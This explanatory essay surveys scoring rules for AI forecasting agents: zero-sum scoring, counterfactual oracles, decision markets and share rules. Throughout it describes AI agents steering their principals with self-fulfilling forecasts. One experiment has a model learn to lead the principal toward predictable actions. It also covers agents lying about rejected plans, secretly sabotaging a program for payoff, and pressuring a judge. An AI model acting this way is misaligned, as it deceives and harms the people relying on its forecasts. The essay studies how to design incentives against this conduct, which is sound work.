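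Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless those questions count for proportionally more.

To keep the forecasts honest, the company must sometimes choose the worse plan, which lowers its average chance of an on-time release from 50% to 47.5%. The same approach is much harder to accept in the intensive care unit, where extra care cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. If the unit withheld that care from 1% of patients, ten of every 1,000 would go without it, and about seven of those ten would die who would otherwise have lived. If the agent doubts that the hospital would really withhold the care, it has no reason to be honest about that option.

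Making the bad choice rarer creates other problems. If its probability is 1%, the agent's score on that choice is multiplied by 100, so the agent's honesty depends on rare and very large penalties. Hudson says training also takes more data as the probability shrinks. At 1%, a model would get only about ten chances in 1,000 decisions to learn from the bad choice.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run the scheme as a market. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of hiring the contractor, and a contract pays $10 if the contractor is hired and ships on time, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the contractor has a 25% chance of shipping on time would value the contract at 25 cents, so people can still read the price as a probability. Traders can't lose more than they paid, but in this case they would lose all of it 97.5% of the time.

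Where the same forecast applies to many similar cases, a principal can avoid choosing at random. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating how far the forecast was from the true probability and charging the agent only for that gap. For a forecast f and n cases, of which a share p̂ succeeded, the penalty is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Suppose the company installs the program at 20 offices, the agent forecasts a 90% chance that each office will be ready on time, and 16 are. The average Brier penalty is 0.17, but most of that arises because the outcome is unpredictable. The new penalty is about 0.002. On average, it equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, so the agent gains nothing by making the installations more predictable.

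The calculation assumes that the offices succeed or fail independently. If one bug delays all of them together, p̂ is either 0 or 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary Brier penalty. The agent then has the same incentive to steer as before.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose scoring a forecast only when it can't influence anyone. They consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. With a small probability, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero, its operators shut it down, and only then do people read the answer.

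Such an oracle scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose that without any forecast, 15% of the banks in the newspaper example would suffer a run. The oracle forecasts 15%, however readers would react. By the formula for readers' reactions, publishing 15% lowers the actual rate to about 12.5%. The forecast is slightly too high, but the oracle has no reason to announce that a run is certain, which was the best-scoring forecast under the ordinary Brier rule.

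Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned between 0 and 25. If people did read it, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6, then earned 7.8 after the forecast was published. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, because the company would then have earned 10.5.

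The scheme suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to use its predictions to prevent those risks. To do that, they need to know what would happen if nobody warned them.

It is less useful for choosing between actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment even when nobody has read the prediction. A hospital that wanted forecasts for several treatments would again have to try some it might not otherwise have chosen.

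Training is also slow, because the oracle learns only from unread forecasts. If the payroll agent posts one forecast a week and the company leaves 1% of them unread, the agent gets a score about once every two years. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which forecasts go unread only inside the model that the agent uses for planning. The company can then read every forecast, but it has to trust the agent's model of what would happen if the company didn't read them.

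Other forecasters can undo the protection. If the company asks a second oracle whenever it can't read the first one's answer, the first oracle will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast. Two newspapers with separate oracles have the same problem if they leave forecasts unread on different days, because each oracle learns from days when readers were reacting to the other's forecast. Leaving both forecasts unread on the same days could avoid this. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that the safety of such oracles depends on these interactions, on exactly which imagined world the oracle predicts, and on how the model represents that world internally.

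Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This limits the harm it can do but leaves it with a motive to steer. An oracle rewarded for naming the share that will rise most can still gain if investors buy whichever share it names.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's scheme needs neither random choices nor unread forecasts. The principal asks at least two agents for forecasts under every plan, carries out one plan and scores only the forecasts for that plan. Agent i receives

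Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − [sum of s(pⱼ, y) over the other agents] / (n − 1),

where s is a symmetric, strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, pᵢ is the agent's forecast for the chosen plan, y is the outcome and n is the number of agents. Each agent gets its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so the payments add up to zero.

Steering the company towards the contractor would raise every honest agent's Brier score by about 0.06. An agent's rivals would gain as much as it does, so its payment wouldn't change. For any given plan, the agent can't affect its rivals' scores, so it still does best by forecasting honestly.

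The proof assumes that every agent knows the true probabilities. An agent that reports them honestly never expects a payment below zero, because no rival's forecasts can score better on average. In equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own forecasts, so each expects at least zero. Since the payments add up to zero, each must expect exactly zero.

Hudson then shows that if a lie misled the principal, some agent could earn more than zero. Suppose the company believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan and picks the plan that looks best. If one agent claims that the contractor has a 60% chance, the company hires the contractor, and an honest rival earns 0.12 at the liar's expense. If both agents claim that the present team has only a 20% chance, the company also hires the contractor. But if either agent instead reported the team's true 50% chance, the company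 would keep the team and that agent would earn 0.09. In every equilibrium, the company therefore chooses its best plan and gets honest forecasts for it.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this whatever the principal's preferences must be zero-sum, apart from an added amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

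The agents have no strict incentive to be honest about plans that the principal rejects, although a rival can profit from exposing a big enough lie. A principal that wants reliable forecasts for several plans can choose at random among them, leaving out any it finds unacceptable, so the intensive care unit would never have to withhold care. A long list of plans doesn't make the scheme impractical, because a principal can find the best of 1,000 plans in about ten comparisons by repeatedly halving the list.

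The same idea can work for a single published forecast. Suppose the newspaper publishes one agent's forecast of a bank run, and a rival that can predict how readers will react sees it before making a secret forecast of its own. If the published forecast is p and the chance of a run becomes f(p), the first agent's expected score is −(p − f(p))² under zero-sum Brier scoring. It scores zero at any of the three fixed points, 10%, 60% or 90%, and loses about 0.003 by announcing that a run is certain. This scoring removes the agent's incentive to cause a run but gives it no incentive to prevent one.

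### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in a simulated choice among eight actions with eight possible outcomes. Eight variables described the situation, and a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions that looked better. Training took account of how each forecast affected the principal's choice, so it directly rewarded steering.

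The model trained without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate on the actions the principal chose. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the principal's utility stopped improving. The model had learned to lead the principal to actions that were easier to predict. A developer who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would have picked this model. With zero-sum training, both accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept improving.

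In a second experiment, Hudson tried to correct models that had already learned to steer. One version of zero-sum training compared a model with an exact copy of itself. Another compared two slightly different forecasts that the same model made with random parts of its network switched off. This version removed steering faster and more completely than ordinary training that ignored how forecasts affected the principal's choice.

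Training a model against an exact copy of itself did no better than ordinary training that treats outcomes as given, because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. A developer who already uses the ordinary method may therefore gain little by adding the copy. Zero-sum scoring would mainly be useful for agents that choose their forecasts to maximise their score, but the experiment used small networks that did no such planning.

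### When forecasters know different things

The proof fails if the agents have different information, because each agent then earns most where its rivals are most wrong. Suppose the payroll agent's rival knows nothing and forecasts 50% for both plans. That forecast happens to be right for the present team but wrong for the contractor, so the payroll agent expects to earn 0.06 if the company hires the contractor and nothing if it keeps the team.

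If the company averages the two agents' forecasts, the payroll agent can get the contractor hired by understating the team's chance. Honest forecasts average 50% for the team and 37.5% for the contractor. If the payroll agent claims that the team has only a 20% chance, the team's average falls to 35%, below the contractor's.

The company could block this lie by believing the most favourable forecast for each plan, but then an honest mistake could mislead it. If the rival sincerely thinks the contractor has a 60% chance, the company will hire the contractor even if the payroll agent tells the truth.

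Decision markets have a similar flaw if they cancel all bets on rejected plans, as the economist Robin Hanson originally proposed. In an example from Chen and colleagues, traders give solar energy a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind energy a two-fifths chance. The last trader knows that solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader reports only this, the company chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

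Copies of one model have the same information, which is why Hudson considers the problem less serious for them. But they also share the same mistakes, so competition between them won't reveal information the model lacks. Each copy must also treat the other's forecast as fixed. If it reasons that the other copy will always match its forecast, it expects a reward of zero whatever it forecasts and has no reason to be accurate.

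A contest can also distort decisions when one of the contestants makes them. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government that acts and an opposition that says what it would have done. One of them is better informed, and each wants voters to think it is the better-informed one. If they choose at the same time, voters can use a scoring system to find out which knows more. But when there are only two options, no such system can also guarantee more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and tossing a coin would already achieve half. A company that let one AI system run a project while another criticised it, and kept the system with the better score, could face the same trade-off.

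### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Honest forecasts can still mislead a principal that asks about the wrong outcomes. Hudson and colleagues describe a company deciding whether to replace its software. It values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The chances of these results are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% with the old software, and 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% with the new software. If a forecast gives only the combined chance of two results, the company treats the two as equally likely.

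| Outcomes listed in the forecast | Value of old system | Value of new system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Keep old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Keep old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | Switch to new |

Grouping the two kinds of success does no harm, but grouping the two kinds of failure hides the new system's high risk of a major failure. The company wants an agent to find the shortest list that doesn't mislead it. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single agent do this. The shortest possible list is sometimes enough, so the rule would have to give it the highest score, and the agent would then offer it every time.

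Their solution adds a checker that can split the proposer's groups. Let S₁ be the simplicity of the proposer's list and S₂ that of the checker's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the company would make the same decision with either list, the proposer receives 2S₁ − S₂ and the checker receives S₂ − 2S₁. If the checker's extra detail would change the decision, the proposer also loses four points to the checker. This is more than the proposer could gain from simplicity, so in equilibrium it offers the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision. The company can combine this scoring rule with zero-sum scoring of forecasts to get honest forecasts for the outcomes on the list.

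A model first learned to reveal an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit, and a second model could still identify the digit more than 98.5% of the time. Hudson and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5 for tests that would help Claude Sonnet 5 judge which of two programs was better. A plain request produced almost 14 tests on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the tests became less useful. Prompts that told Opus 5 to maximise its score under the proposer's rules gave a better combination of brevity and accuracy than the ordinary prompts.

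They also trained eight open models with these rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy dropped significantly for only one of the eight. The results suggest that models can learn to select relevant information. But no model had a stake in which program the judge preferred, so the experiments don't show whether the checker would expose a proposer with an incentive to mislead.

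### Whether zero-sum scoring improves on a share

Oesterheld, who developed the share rules with Conitzer, has questioned whether zero-sum scoring is better. Oesterheld argues that a principal with two agents can divide the work between them. One agent recommends a plan and receives a share of the result. The other forecasts the plan's outcome once it is too late to change the choice, and earns a score for accuracy. Unlike zero-sum scoring, this arrangement works even if the two agents have different information.

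Hudson argues that zero-sum scoring is useful mainly because the principal doesn't have to specify its values. If people could do that well enough, Hudson argues, they could train an AI system to pursue those values directly. Oesterheld replies that the principal doesn't have to write down its values in advance, because it only has to judge the one outcome that occurs. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal has to compare whole probability distributions, which can be enormous, and agents could exploit people's poor judgement about risk.

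Hudson thinks it is safer for people to see the likely consequences and choose for themselves than to let a formula for their values in effect choose for them. If people instead judge the outcome afterwards, an agent whose reward depends on the judgement could bribe or threaten the judge. Oesterheld answers Hudson that people can also look at full forecasts and choose for themselves under a share rule. He accepts that zero-sum scoring can serve a wider range of preferences, such as the sports league's wish for evenly matched games, but considers this a minor advantage.

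Boeken and colleagues weaken the case for zero-sum scoring a little further. Adding a small accuracy score to a share can distort the choice between nearly equal plans. They show that this distortion disappears if the principal values results on a scale from 0 to 1, knows that the average values of any two plans differ by more than Δ, and makes the accuracy score worth at most Δ. A single agent then recommends the best plan and honestly forecasts the full range of outcomes. But a principal will rarely know in advance that its plans differ by that much.

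Oesterheld is right that a share doesn't require a complete written account of the principal's values. But the agent's reward still depends on someone's opinion of the result, whereas zero-sum scoring depends only on which outcome occurred. Oesterheld's division of work would be safer if the company buys its two agents from different developers, because they will probably have different information.

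### Forecasters who can also act

Zero-sum scoring assumes that agents influence the outcome only through their forecasts. An agent that can also act, such as the payroll agent that writes part of the code, can profit by surprising its rivals. Suppose everyone gives the program a 90% chance of shipping on time. The table shows the payroll agent's expected payment for three strategies:

| Strategy | Brier score alone | Own Brier score minus rivals' average |
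|---|---|---|
| Forecast 90% and do nothing | −0.09 | 0 |
| Make success certain and forecast 100% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sabotage the program and forecast 0% | 0 | 0.81 |

The ordinary Brier score rewards certain success and certain failure equally, but zero-sum scoring rewards sabotage 81 times as much as making success certain. Zero-sum scoring removes the agent's motive to make the world predictable, but gives an agent that can act in secret a strong motive to make the world unpredictable to others.

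Traders in a prediction market have the same motive, because they profit by being right when the market is wrong. If the market puts the chance of a late release at 10%, a contract that pays $1 for a late release costs about ten cents. A developer who spends $100 on 1,000 of these contracts and then delays the release makes a profit of $900. The Microsoft market on a software release limited this temptation by keeping the stakes small.

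A trader can profit from other people's mistakes without access to the code. Chen and colleagues note that someone who trades more than once may gain by misleading the other traders and then correcting the error. They guarantee honesty only for traders who consider each forecast separately.

A scoring rule of the kind that Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied removes the motive for sabotage. One example is the Brier score with a one-point bonus for an on-time release. An agent that receives this score in full expects 0.81 if it honestly forecasts 90%, and 0 if it sabotages the program and forecasts 0%.

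But the bonus works only if each agent's payment doesn't depend on how its rivals score. If the company subtracts the rivals' average, the bonus cancels out because everyone receives it, and sabotage again earns 0.81. Paying every agent in full is expensive because the company buys the same information many times. Ten agents that all forecast 90% would expect 8.1 points in total, while zero-sum scoring would pay them nothing overall.

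The company could save money by not letting its forecasters work on the project they forecast. It could pay one system a share of the payroll program's value to write it, and have other systems that can't change the code compete to forecast the release date.
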